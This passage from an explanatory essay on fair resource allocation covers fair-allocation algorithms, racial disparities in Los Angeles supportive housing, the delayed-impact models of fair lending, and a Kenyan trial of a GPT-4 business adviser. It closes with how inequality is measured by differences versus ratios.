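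Prioritising the people who would benefit most could also increase inequality between groups. In Kenya, households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults seemed to gain less from the cash. Haushofer and colleagues warn that marginalised groups may often be less able to use help, in which case targeting those who gain most would reinforce existing inequality. They suggest that such groups may need longer support or a different kind of help. Their evidence comes from a one-off grant in a population with relatively little inequality within villages.

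### Equal chances for people who need the resource

Another approach divides people into those who need the resource and those who do not. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) uses "candidates" for the people an allocator would like to reach, such as creditworthy loan applicants. It defines an allocation as fair if candidates in every group have about the same chance of receiving a unit of the resource. The definition adapts equality of opportunity, an earlier standard for classifiers. Elzayn and colleagues regard it as minimal because it does not restrict how the allocator treats people who are not candidates.

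Under this standard, the fair split between groups depends on how well the allocator can identify candidates within each group. If units reach people at random, each candidate has the same chance as everyone else in the group, so the fair split is proportional to group size, which is allocation parity. If units go only to candidates, the fair split gives more to the group with more candidates. With the high-risk people in the example as candidates, an agency with 300 units would give 150 to each group in the first case, and 233 to one group and 67 to the other in the second. A candidate's chance of receiving a unit is 15% in the first case and 33% in the second. The second case is the lottery among high-risk people described above, and it leaves a gap in harm for the same reasons.

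An agency may not know how many candidates there are. If it sends 50 units to a district and all 50 are taken up, it learns only that at least 50 people needed one. Elzayn and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how need varies, any method guaranteed to find a fair allocation must at some point send vast numbers of units to each group in turn. If the number of candidates follows a known type of distribution, such as the Poisson, the agency can use a simpler method: it acts on its best current estimate each day, updates it, and still arrives at the best fair allocation.

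Giving people equal chances of receiving a resource can reduce the number served when the resource must be placed before anyone knows where it will be needed. *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) illustrates this with two villages and two generators. Each week, there is a 40% chance that storms cut the power to two houses in village A, and a 70% chance that they cut it to three houses in village B. Each generator supplies one house and cannot be moved after a storm.

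| Generators in A / B | Chance of a generator for a house in need, A | Chance of a generator for a house in need, B | Houses supplied per week, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 2 | 0% | 67% | 1.4 |
| 1 / 1 | 50% | 33% | 1.1 |
| 2 / 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.8 |

Putting both generators in B supplies the most houses but leaves A without a generator. Of the fixed placements, one in each village comes closest to equal chances, but a lottery can make them equal. If the planners place one generator in each village with probability 80% and both in B with probability 20%, a house in need has a 40% chance of being supplied in either village, and the average number supplied is 1.16.

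Donahue and Kleinberg measure the price of fairness by dividing the greatest possible number of people served by the greatest number served under the fairness requirement. If units are indivisible and lotteries are not allowed, this ratio has no upper limit. If the allocator can split units or use lotteries, and the chances of being served may differ between groups by up to α, the ratio is at most 1/α. Tolerating a difference of 10 percentage points could therefore reduce the number of people served by up to 90%. If the chances must be exactly equal, the ratio again has no upper limit.

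These are worst cases. If demand in every group follows the same curve, scaled to the group's average, the allocation that serves the most people already gives equal chances. This is true of exponential distributions and of Weibull distributions with the same shape. For power-law distributions, where extreme demand is more common, equalising chances reduces the number of people served, but the reduction stays below a fixed limit. An agency therefore needs to know how demand varies, as well as its average level, before it can judge how many fewer people it would serve by equalising chances.

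### When the agency knows one group better

A calibrated score can produce a very unequal allocation even if the groups have equal need. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study cases where an allocator knows more about one group than another, for example because that group has fuller medical records. People in that group who are very likely to need help can then get high scores, while nearly everybody in the other group scores close to the average. A small budget therefore goes mostly to the better-documented group.

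In one simulation, about 23 people per 10,000 in each group need the resource, and there are enough units for 1% of the population. Serving the people with the highest scores sends every unit to the better-documented group and reaches 1.6 people in need per 10,000. Equal opportunity, which requires people in need to have the same chance of receiving a unit in either group, sends nearly three-quarters of the units to the less-documented group. It reaches only 1.1 people in need per 10,000, because many units go to people who do not need them.

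Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this reversal occurs whenever need is equal and one group has more people above every high score. The less the agency knows about who in a group is in need, the more units it takes to reach the same number of them. In extreme cases, nearly all the units go to a group the agency knows almost nothing about, and the agency reaches hardly anybody in need.

An alternative, achievable equal opportunity, equalises the share of people in need who are reached, but counts only those the agency could have reached by spending its whole budget on their group. Suppose an agency has 100 units, and each group has the same number of people in need. In the better-documented group, the 100 people with the highest scores each have a 40% chance of needing help, so the agency could reach 40 people in need. In the other group, the top 100 each have a 10% chance, so it could reach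 10. Ordinary equal opportunity gives 20 units to the better-documented group and 80 to the other, reaching 8 people in need in each. Achievable equal opportunity gives each group 50 units, reaching 20 of the possible 40 in the first group and 5 of the possible 10 in the second. The total is 25, compared with 16 under ordinary equal opportunity and 40 with no fairness requirement.

With two groups, the achievable version always reaches at least half as many people in need as an unrestricted policy would, and with m groups it reaches at least 1/m as many. In exchange, it holds the agency to a lower standard for the less-documented group. In the example, that group's members in need are a quarter as likely to get help as those in the other group, solely because the agency has poorer information about them. Better records would raise both the number of them the agency could reach and the number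 this standard requires it to reach.

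## The same resource can help one group less

The homes people are placed in can differ greatly, but an agency that counts placements treats each one as the same amount of help. In a Portland State University podcast (2022), the researchers Norweeta Milburn and Earl Edwards describe the range of permanent supportive housing in Los Angeles. Some residents have two-bedroom flats, others have studios with shared bathrooms, and one grandmother lived in a single room with no kitchen. The quality of the services varies too.

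The average benefit in a group therefore depends on which versions of the resource its members get. Let q(g, v) be the fraction of group g's recipients who get version v, and b(g, v) their average benefit from it. Then:

b(g) = Σ q(g, v) × b(g, v)

Suppose a good flat lowers the risk of returning to homelessness by 40 percentage points and a poor one by 20, whoever lives there. If a quarter of group A's recipients and three-quarters of group B's get good flats, the risk falls by an average of 25 points for recipients in A and 35 for those in B. This can happen even when the same share of each group receives a flat.

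The same flat may also help members of one group less. A building manager may enforce the lease more strictly against them, or support may stop when they move out, leaving them to deal with landlords who discriminate. Savings and relatives help people stay housed once support ends, but someone with neither may gain more from a placement because the alternative is worse.

### Between recommendation and receipt

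Some groups may lose out before anybody moves in. Equalised faithfulness, the check that Jo and colleagues propose for this stage, compares people who were recommended for the same resource. Let T be the resource that the case manager recommends and A the one that the person receives, which can now be any of several types. The check requires:

P(A = t′ | G = g, T = t) = P(A = t′ | G = h, T = t), for every t and t′

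Suppose case managers recommend 100 people from each group for supportive housing, and 50 from each group move in while the rest get nothing. The groups pass the check because their rates are equal. But if 80 of the 100 people in g are highly vulnerable, compared with 20 of the 100 in h, the 50 who move in from each group could include 40 highly vulnerable people from g and 18 from h. Highly vulnerable people would then have a 50% chance of moving in if they were in g and a 90% chance if they were in h. The conditional version of the check, which compares equally vulnerable people, would detect this difference.

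In Los Angeles, many recipients depend on private landlords. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority's *Report and Recommendations of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2018) cites a federal study in which the city's landlords turned away people with rent vouchers 76% of the time. California law allowed this when the report came out. The figure covers voucher holders of every race, but Black applicants may also face racial discrimination.

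The authority's records for rapid re-housing, which gives short-term help with rent, come close to a test of equalised faithfulness. Between 2014 and 2018, 56% of Black single adults who enrolled found housing through the programme, compared with 55% of white single adults. Black adults waited an average of 70 days and white adults 65. Among families the rate was 52% for both, but Black families waited 95 days and white families 86. These figures do not compare people with the same level of vulnerability. Studies elsewhere have found larger differences. *Impact of Demographic Factors and Other Characteristics on Housing Outcomes at Discharge* reports that most research in the past decade has found that Black homeless people are less likely to be rehoused than white homeless people. It suggests landlord discrimination as one possible cause, along with differences in illness, employment and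 financial help from relatives.

As with Medicare, the same event can count as a difference in share or in benefit, depending on what we define as the resource. A landlord's refusal reduces the benefit if the resource is a recommendation, but reduces the share of the group served if the resource is a home.

### Equal placement and unequal returns in Los Angeles

The homelessness authority set up its committee in 2018, after a count showed that Black people made up 9% of the county's population but 40% of its homeless population. The committee found no shortfall in placements. In 2017, Black people made up 44% of people in the system's permanent housing programmes, slightly more than their share of the homeless population. White people made up 18% of people in the programmes and 20% of the homeless population.

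Outcomes after people left supportive housing were much less equal. Of the single adults who left between 2010 and 2016, 14.2% of Black people and 7.3% of white people returned to a shelter or street outreach programme within a year. Among families with children, the rates were 13.5% and 3.7%, even though the same share of both groups (58%) had left their housing. White families made up only 8% of enrolments, so their rate is less certain. After rapid re-housing, the rates for single adults were almost the same, at 3.4% for Black people and 3.7% for white people.

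These rates leave out everyone who stayed in supportive housing. If a group's most secure residents stay and only those in difficulty leave, its leavers could have a high rate of return even though few of the group's members return overall.

In *Inequity in the Permanent Supportive Housing System in Los Angeles*, Edwards, Milburn and colleagues (2021) responded to the committee's call for further research by combining administrative records with interviews and focus groups. California Policy Lab's *Report Finds and Explores Anti-Black Racial Inequities in Who Returns to Homelessness* (2021) gives their results. Between 2010 and 2019, about 25% of Black single adults in supportive housing left and became homeless again, either on the street or in temporary accommodation. Black residents were 39% more likely to do so than white residents, which implies a white rate of about 18%.

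The difference fell to 19% when the researchers adjusted for demographics, previous homelessness, past use of services, housing type and housing programme. The fall could partly reflect baseline risk, if Black residents had longer histories of homelessness. But adjusting for housing type and programme also removes any effect of placing Black residents in worse buildings, which would be a difference in benefit. The 19% figure therefore does not measure the housing system's contribution to the gap. It would understate that contribution if Black residents got worse placements, and overstate it if they faced greater risks that the records do not capture.

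### What residents and staff described

The researchers also spoke to 14 programme managers, 11 case managers and 8 Black residents. Milburn said in the Portland State University interview that case managers had to meet placement targets and often found it easier to match Black clients with Black landlords or mostly Black neighbourhoods. Some clients did not want to live there. Edwards said that they were rejecting only the worst housing in South Los Angeles, on blocks they knew to be unsafe. According to the California Policy Lab, some residents of buildings reserved for supportive housing, particularly Black women, felt unsafe and said that staff often ignored their complaints.

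Programme staff described discriminatory enforcement of leases. A case manager told Edwards about a client whose son often stayed longer than the lease allowed. After threats of eviction, the man moved out. California Policy Lab's *Black Resident's Experiences and Outcomes in Permanent Supportive Housing in Los Angeles*, the study's project page, also lists discrimination during housing searches and case managers' low pay among the problems the researchers examined. Residents and case managers said high staff turnover made it harder to give consistent support.

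Many residents hoped to move from supportive housing to an ordinary federal rent voucher, which would give them more choice about where to live and free them from the stigma of a programme associated with mental illness. But some felt unprepared for the private market and lost contact with their case managers after leaving.

These accounts suggest ways a placement could help Black residents less, but they cannot show how much of the gap each one explains. Eight residents are too few to establish how common the problems are, and the researchers did not interview white residents for comparison.

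### Higher risk, lower benefit or both

A higher rate of return among one group's recipients does not prove that they benefited less. The rate equals their baseline risk minus their benefit, so a gap between groups can come from different baseline risks, different benefits, or both. The table uses return rates of 25% for Black residents and 18% for white residents, with invented figures for the rates without housing.

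| Explanation | Returns without housing, Black / white | Returns with housing, Black / white | Benefit in points, Black / white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, equal benefit | 65% / 58% | 25% / 18% | 40 / 40 |
| Equal risk, lower benefit | 58% / 58% | 25% / 18% | 33 / 40 |
| Higher risk, higher benefit | 75% / 58% | 25% / 18% | 50 / 40 |

To choose between these explanations, researchers need to estimate what would have happened to the same people without supportive housing. Schachner, Schmidt and Painter (2025), in *Assessing Racial Heterogeneity in “Housing First” Supports’ Effectiveness Among Older Adults*, estimated this from people in emergency shelters. They analysed 254,061 periods of service for 155,558 adults in Los Angeles County between 2013 and 2019, and checked whether each person came back for another homelessness service by the end of 2019.

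After a shelter stay, 56% of Black adults and 48% of white adults came back, compared with 39% and 35% after supportive housing. Black adults were still more likely to return after supportive housing, but their rate was 17 points lower than after a shelter stay, while the rate for white adults was 13 points lower. If the housing caused these differences, Black adults, who had the higher baseline risk, also benefited more.

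Even so, supportive housing could have done little to narrow the gap across the whole population, because it accounted for only 2% of the services in the study. If 2% of each group received it, a benefit 4 points larger for Black recipients would narrow the overall gap by less than 0.1 points.

The difference in benefit varied with age. At 25 to 44, supportive housing had about the same estimated effect for Black and white adults. At 65 and over, the return rate after supportive housing was 29 percentage points lower than after a shelter stay for Black adults, and 12 points lower for white adults. *When Housing Homeless Older Adults, Race Matters* (National Alliance to End Homelessness, 2026), a summary of the research, gives modelled figures of 30 and 9 points. The exact figures are uncertain because the study's proportions imply that the oldest group included at most about 100 supportive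 housing placements for Black adults and 70 for white adults.

An analysis of a longer period found a smaller difference. Schachner, Painter and Schmidt (2025), in *Assessing Heterogeneity in Homelessness Risk and Housing First Supports’ Effectiveness by Race*, extended the records to 2023 and counted only returns to shelters or street outreach. Among people aged 55 and over, supportive housing lowered the estimated risk of returning by 34 percentage points for Black adults and 30 for white adults. Among those aged 25 to 54, the effects did not differ significantly.

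None of this comes from a randomised trial. People who obtain supportive housing may, for example, be better at dealing with officials and so more likely to stay housed anyway. The researchers adjusted for disabilities, previous homelessness and other recorded differences, but the records may omit important risks. *Addressing racial and ethnic disparities in premature exits from permanent supportive housing* identifies substance use disorders as a main contributor to evictions and other unwanted exits, and reports that they are more common among minority residents than white residents. The Los Angeles records show substance abuse in only 5% of cases, and less often for Black adults than for white adults of the same age. The outcome measure is also incomplete, because someone who leaves the county or sleeps rough without meeting an outreach worker counts as not having returned to homelessness.

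### Why older Black residents might gain more

Schachner and colleagues expected older Black residents to benefit more because they had greater health problems and longer histories of homelessness, which supportive housing is meant to address. The data did not support this explanation. The researchers then assessed the quality of 288 supportive housing programmes with a method used to rate schools in education research. They estimated how much more or less often each programme's residents returned than similar people in an average programme. A programme one standard deviation better than average lowered the risk of returning by 6 points.

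Among people aged 65 and over who rented from private landlords through supportive housing, Black residents were in programmes that lowered the risk of return by 3 points more than average, while White residents' programmes were about average. This could explain part of the difference in benefit, but the finding may be partly circular because the researchers rated each programme by its own residents' return rates.

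Interviews with 40 older residents suggested why the groups might end up in different programmes. White residents put more weight on living in a desirable neighbourhood, perhaps giving up better services to do so. Few residents planned to move out, but most who did were white, and they were more optimistic about finding another home. Black residents tended to accept any neighbourhood and were reluctant to leave. Better housing prospects could therefore reduce the benefit of supportive housing if they encourage people to leave too early.

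In the 2021 study, Black residents wanted to move on and staff described discriminatory treatment. In the 2025 interviews, by contrast, Schachner and colleagues found no evidence that older Black residents had more trouble with building managers than other residents did. Conflict was more common in buildings reserved for supportive housing, whatever the resident's race. Age may explain the difference between the studies, but both interviewed few people. The National Alliance to End Homelessness says another project is now investigating why people leave supportive housing and become homeless again.

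### Disaster aid and wealth

In the United States, more federal disaster aid has been associated with wider wealth gaps between groups. In *Damages Done* (2019), the sociologists Junia Howell and James Elliott followed a nationally representative sample of Americans from 1999 to 2013, combining survey data on wealth with records of disaster damage and federal aid in each respondent's county. Wealth inequality by race, education and home ownership increased with damage. Among counties with the same level of damage, inequality grew more where the Federal Emergency Management Agency provided more aid.

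White residents of counties that received at least $900 million in aid over the period accumulated about $55,000 more wealth than similar white residents of counties that received $1,000. Black residents of the high-aid counties accumulated about $82,000 less than similar Black residents of the low-aid counties. One possible reason is that rebuilding raises property values, which benefits owners but can raise rents for tenants.

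The aid may not have caused these differences. Counties that receive large sums may also have faster-growing housing markets, which would enrich homeowners even without aid, and white families are more likely to own homes. The county totals do not show which families received money. Black families might have received less aid, benefited less from the same amount, or both, so the study cannot show what equal payments to each family would have done.

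### When uniform programmes widen health gaps

In a 2008 article, Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin described a similar problem in public health, which they called the "inequality paradox". It concerns programmes that try to lower risk across a whole population. People with more money, education and social support are often better able to act on health advice or use a new service. If they are also healthier to begin with, a programme can improve average health while widening the health gap. Their argument is mainly theoretical, and they propose keeping population-wide programmes and adding work with vulnerable groups.

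Theo Lorenc, Mark Petticrew and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 2013 study of systematic reviews of public-health measures in high-income countries. They found some evidence that media campaigns and workplace smoking bans widened health inequalities between richer and poorer groups. Higher tobacco prices, structural changes to workplaces and the direct provision of resources seemed to narrow them. For many other kinds of programme, the reviews did not contain enough data to judge the effect on inequalities.

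A media campaign works only if people notice the advice and can follow it. A higher tobacco price affects every smoker and takes a larger share of a poorer smoker's income, so it can narrow the gap in smoking between richer and poorer people. However, poorer smokers who do not quit have less money left for everything else.

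## When receiving the resource does harm

If a resource harms a group's recipients on average, giving it to more of the group's members raises the group's rate of harm. Suppose groups A and B have baseline risks of 40% and 20%, as in the first worked example, and a resource lowers a recipient's risk by 10 percentage points in B but raises it by 5 in A. If an agency serves 15% of each group, the harm rate falls to 18.5% in B and rises to 40.75% in A. A's harm rate would be lowest, at 40%, if the agency served no one in A.

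Loans help borrowers who repay but harm those who default. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) used a model of lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* to examine whether fairness rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group improve its position.

### How lending changes a group's average score

Each applicant in the model has a credit score, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. A bank sets a minimum score for each group and lends to everyone above it, so the minimum also determines the group's approval rate. A borrower's score rises if they repay and falls if they default. Rejected applicants keep their scores.

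In their simulation, Liu and colleagues assume that repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. For a borrower whose probability of repaying is p, the expected change is:

75 × p − 150 × (1 − p) = 225 × p − 150

A borrower's score rises on average only if their chance of repaying is greater than two in three. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, while one with a 40% chance loses 60. The change in a group's average score is the share of its members who get loans multiplied by the average change among those borrowers.

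The bank has its own break-even point. If it earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses four on a default, it profits only from borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. If it loses ten, the threshold is about 91%. Liu and colleagues assume the bank's threshold is higher than the borrower's, because a default costs the bank the sum it lent while repayment earns it only the interest. Under this assumption, a bank that maximises profit doesn't lend to anyone whose score it expects to fall, so its lending cannot lower any group's average score.

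### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot the change in a group's average score against its approval rate and call the result the outcome curve. The table gives points on the curve for an invented group A, whose members fall into five equal bands. The bank lends to the most creditworthy band first.

| Approval rate in A | Chance of repaying in the band just added | Expected change per borrower in that band | Change in A's average score |
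|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12 |
| 60% | 60% | −15 | +9 |
| 80% | 40% | −60 | −3 |
| 100% | 20% | −105 | −24 |

The curve rises while the bank is adding people with more than a two-in-three chance of repaying, then falls. It has a single peak because each new borrower is no more likely to repay than the last.

Liu and colleagues divide the curve into regions by comparing the change in average score at each approval rate with the change a profit-maximising bank would produce. A bank that loses four units on a default would lend only to A's top band, which raises the group's average by 10.5 points. Approval rates between 20% and 50% produce a larger rise, which counts as relative improvement. Between 50% and 75%, the average still rises, but by less than 10.5 points. This is relative harm, as is any approval rate below 20%. Above 75%, the average score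 falls, which Liu and colleagues call active harm.

### What a fairness rule does to the approval rate

In a second group, B, four-fifths of people have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance. Without any fairness rule, the bank lends to 80% of B and 20% of A. Allocation parity would require it to lend to the same share of each group, and the share it chooses depends on how large the groups are.

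If A and B are the same size, the most profitable common rate is 40%. A's average score then rises by 12 points, its largest possible gain, although half of B's good borrowers lose their loans. If A is a fifth of the population, the profit from lending to B outweighs the losses on A, so the bank sets the common rate at 80%, and A's average score falls by 3 points.

For a lender, equal opportunity means approving the same share of the people who would repay in each group. The table compares the three policies when group A is a fifth of the population.

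| Policy | Approval rate, A / B | Change in average score, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20% / 80% | +10.5 / +51 |
| Equal opportunity | 60% / 69% | +9 / +44 |
| Equal approval rates | 80% / 80% | −3 / +51 |

Equal opportunity avoids active harm here, but Liu and colleagues show that it does not always do so. In some populations, it lowers the disadvantaged group's average score while equal approval rates raise it. Equal opportunity can also give the group fewer loans than a profit-maximising bank would, if the bank already approves a larger share of the good borrowers in that group than in the other.

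### The simulation with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They compared Black and white people, setting their shares of the population at 18% and 82%. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next 18 to 24 months.

When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, equal approval rates led it to lend so widely that Black people's average score fell. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation had similar effects on that average, and neither lowered it. When the loss was ten times the gain, none of the three policies lowered the average.

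Equal approval rates are safer when defaults cost the bank more, because the bank then chooses a lower common rate. In the invented example, a bank that loses ten units on a default would lend to nobody in A if it could choose freely. If it had to approve equal shares, it would lend to 20% of each group, and A's average would rise by 10.5 points. Equal approval rates can therefore help a disadvantaged group when a lender is much more cautious than the group's own interests require.

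A bank may also underestimate how likely members of the disadvantaged group are to repay. Suppose borrowers in A's third and fourth bands each have a 70% chance of repaying, while the bank estimates 60% and 40%. The bank still approves 80% of each group, but A's average now rises by 15 points. Liu and colleagues find more generally that this kind of underestimation makes fairness rules less likely to do harm.

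The simulation uses real scores and repayment rates, but the loans and their consequences are hypothetical, so it does not show that equal approval rates have hurt Black borrowers at any actual bank.

### Sensitivity to the assumed score changes

The gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 are assumptions, and changing them can reverse the conclusion. If a default removed 75 points, borrowers would break even at a 50% chance of repaying, and an 80% approval rate would raise A's average by 18 points instead of lowering it by 3. If a default removed 300 points, the average would fall by 45. The bank would approve the same people in every case because its profits do not depend on borrowers' later scores. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates lending over time, also finds that long-term fairness depends on the bank's lending rule and on assumptions such as how much the bank values different results.

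In *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) restate the lending model as a causal diagram and note that it leaves out the further financial problems that being refused a loan could create. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this omission. They regard the effect of a refusal on a credit score as small compared with that of a default, and show how to add it to the model.

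If each refusal lowered the applicant's score by 20 points, A's average would fall by 7 points under equal approval rates and by 5.5 under profit maximisation. Equal approval would still be worse, but by 1.5 points instead of 13.5. If the bank lent to nobody in A, the average would fall by 20 points. The test for active harm compares a group's average score with its level before the lending, which is the same as comparing it with no lending only if refusals do no damage.

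### Many rounds and other measures of welfare

A credit score also measures only part of what a loan does for the borrower. A loan that pays for urgent medical treatment, for instance, may be worth having even if the borrower later defaults.

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model from one round to many. People who repaid could borrow again, and repayments and defaults in each round changed the scores the bank saw in the next. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes the results of 100 rounds under profit maximisation and equal opportunity. Equal opportunity sometimes led the bank to accept lower scores from the disadvantaged group. More of these borrowers defaulted, and the credit gap between the groups grew wider than under profit maximisation. But the disadvantaged group also received many more loans, so whether it was better off depends on whether we measure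 welfare by credit scores or access to credit.

The simulations also showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity in every round without satisfying it overall. Suppose a bank approves 80% of good borrowers in both groups one year and 40% the next. If one group has 100 good borrowers in the first year and 50 in the second, the bank approves 67% of them over the two years. If the other group has 50 and then 100, the bank approves 53%.

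In the one-round model, profit maximisation never lowers a group's average score. But *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) finds that over repeated rounds, lenders who maximise returns separately in each group can produce a "Matthew effect", in which an initial advantage keeps growing. Even under a policy designed for the long run, groups can fare very differently early on. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), which also starts from American credit scores, the groups' chances of getting and repaying a loan differ widely for the first 20 rounds before ending up close together.

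Applicants may also give up after repeated refusals. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates this and finds that lending without a fairness rule can appear to become fairer because disadvantaged people stop applying.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares lenders trained to equalise wealth with lenders trained to satisfy equal opportunity, in a simulation where application rates respond to past decisions. Under equal opportunity, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. The most successful version of the wealth rule closed the wealth gap while keeping two-thirds of the maximum profit, and nearly everyone got a loan. But borrowers in this simulation gain wealth if they repay and lose nothing if they default. Lending more widely cannot make anybody poorer, so the simulation does not test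 the danger that Liu and colleagues describe.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, provides evidence from a randomised trial that receiving a resource can do harm. In 2023 the researchers recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, including farmers, food sellers and clothing traders. They gave 322 of them access to an AI adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered each business question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 received links to training guides. According to Columbia Business School, the researchers tracked the owners' revenues and profits for about two and a half months.

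The adviser had no detectable effect on average. But among owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the trial, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Among owners above the median, those with the adviser may have done over 15% better. After Otis and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the loss was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.02), but the gain was not (p = 0.09).

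These groups are defined by past performance, not by a protected characteristic. Otis and colleagues found no clear difference in the adviser's effect between men and other participants, so the trial does not show that equal access would widen a gap between the sexes.

The weaker performers had as much access to the adviser as the stronger performers and were at least as likely to use it. Among those given the adviser, 90% of weaker performers asked it at least one question, compared with 86% of stronger performers. Both asked about similar things and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Access to the adviser raised the proportion of weaker performers who reported using discounts or advertising by 12 percentage points, from 41%, with no clear change among stronger performers.

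In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and colleagues attribute the difference between weaker and stronger performers' results to judgement. Weaker performers tended to follow generic suggestions, cutting prices or spending more on advertising without attracting enough new business to cover the cost. Stronger performers more often chose ideas that suited their business. One internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomise which suggestions people followed, so they cannot say how much of the loss came from price cuts and advertising.

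On these estimates, giving the adviser only to stronger performers would have widened the gap less than giving it to everyone, because weaker performers would have avoided a loss. Other measures might reduce the harm without excluding them. Otis and colleagues suggest giving the AI more information about each business and warning users about tactics that erode profit margins. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use the advice. A model more capable than GPT-4 might also make fewer harmful suggestions.

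### Who loses in other AI trials

Other workplace studies do not suggest that AI generally harms weaker workers. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, while the quality of the most experienced agents' work occasionally declined. Otis and colleagues argue that people doing narrow tasks can often use AI's output almost unchanged, whereas people running a business must decide which advice to follow.

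Equal access can also lead to unequal use. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. The lowest-rated fifth used the AI tool 39.3% of the time and the highest-rated fifth 18.3%. As with Medicare, the groups received different shares of the resource if it is defined as use, but if it is defined as access, the difference in use may lead to unequal benefit from equal shares.

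An apparent harm may reflect a change in the work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a trial in which AI screened out uninterested customers before passing the rest to sales staff. High-skilled workers maintained or improved their speed, while low-skilled workers became slower because the remaining cases were harder. Time per case is therefore a poor measure of harm here.

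Trials also need to report more than the change in the gap. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) sets out a randomised experiment that estimates how access to an AI assistant changes the difference in performance between people with more and less education. Its regression equation is:

performance = β₀ + β₁ × High + β₂ × AI + β₃ × High × AI + error

High equals 1 for people with more education and 0 for people with less, and AI equals 1 for people with access to the assistant. The effect of access is β₂ for the less educated group and β₂ + β₃ for the more educated group, so β₃ is the change in the gap. We need β₂ to know whether access made the less educated group worse off, because a β₃ of 8 points could mean that this group gained 2 points while the other gained 10, or that it lost 5 while the other gained 3.

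## Equal outcomes can be defined in conflicting ways

Two agencies that both want equal outcomes can disagree about which group an allocation favours. One may measure the gap between groups in percentage points and the other as a ratio. They may also differ on whether to compare final outcomes or improvements, whether to count people who received nothing, and how long to follow everyone.

### Differences and ratios

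In the first worked example, a resource that lowered every recipient's risk by 10 percentage points cut group A's harm rate from 40% to 38.5% and group B's from 20% to 18.5%. The difference stayed at 20 points, but the ratio of A's rate to B's rose from 2 to 2.08. A resource that halved recipients' risk narrowed the difference to 18.5 points and left the ratio at 2. An agency that tracks the ratio would conclude that the first resource increased inequality and the second had no effect on it, while an agency that tracks the difference would conclude that the first had no effect and the second reduced inequality.

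Ratios and differences both show whether two groups are exactly equal, but a gap can grow by one measure and not by the other. *When the technical is also normative* explains that using a ratio assumes inequality is unchanged when everyone's health changes by the same proportion, while using a difference assumes it is unchanged when everyone's health changes by the same amount.

*Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) reports that two measures of racial inequality in American prostate cancer deaths moved in opposite directions between 1990 and 2005. The yearly death rate fell by 24 per 100,000 among Black men and 13 among white men, so the difference between the two rates narrowed from 42.3 to 31.3. But the rate fell by 31% among Black men and 36% among white men, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 2.18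 to 2.38. Researchers who used only the ratio concluded that racial inequality had increased.

The pattern can reverse when a problem is getting worse. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, obesity rose from 13.8% to 24.1% among less educated American men and from 8.6% to 17.1% among more educated men. The difference grew from 5.2 to 7 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41.

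Harper and colleagues argue that relying on the ratio alone implies that equality matters regardless of how healthy people are. If prostate cancer deaths fell to 2.2 per 100,000 among Black men and 1.0 among white men, the ratio would be slightly higher than in 1990, though hardly anyone would be dying of the disease. Asada (2010), in *On the Choice of Absolute or Relative Inequality Measures*, replies that someone concerned only with inequality within one population could use either the ratio or the difference. The difference doesn't show the overall level of harm either, since it is 20 points whether the rates are 40% and 20% or 80% and 60%, but reporting both groups' rates avoids this problem.

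There is also a practical argument for using differences. *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education in Scotland and England and Wales compare* describes the view of Johan Mackenbach and co-authors that a smaller absolute difference should count as success, because ratios are harder to reduce while health is improving. For the ratio to fall, the worse-off group's rate has to fall by a larger proportion than the better-off group's. This is possible, as some relative measures of mortality inequality have improved in both Great Britain and the United States.

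Ratios also depend on whether we count harms or good outcomes. When the rates of harm in A and B fall from 40% and 20% to 38.5% and 18.5%, the rates of good outcomes rise from 60% and 80% to 61.5% and 81.5%. A's rate of good outcomes moves closer to equality, from 75% to 75.5% of B's, but its rate of harm moves further away, from 2 to 2.08 times B's. *Progress against inequalities in mortality*, which covers 15 European countries from 1990 to 2015, found much more favourable trends in ratios of years lived than in ratios of years lost. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* therefore advises decision-makers to define the outcome the same way when comparing policies.

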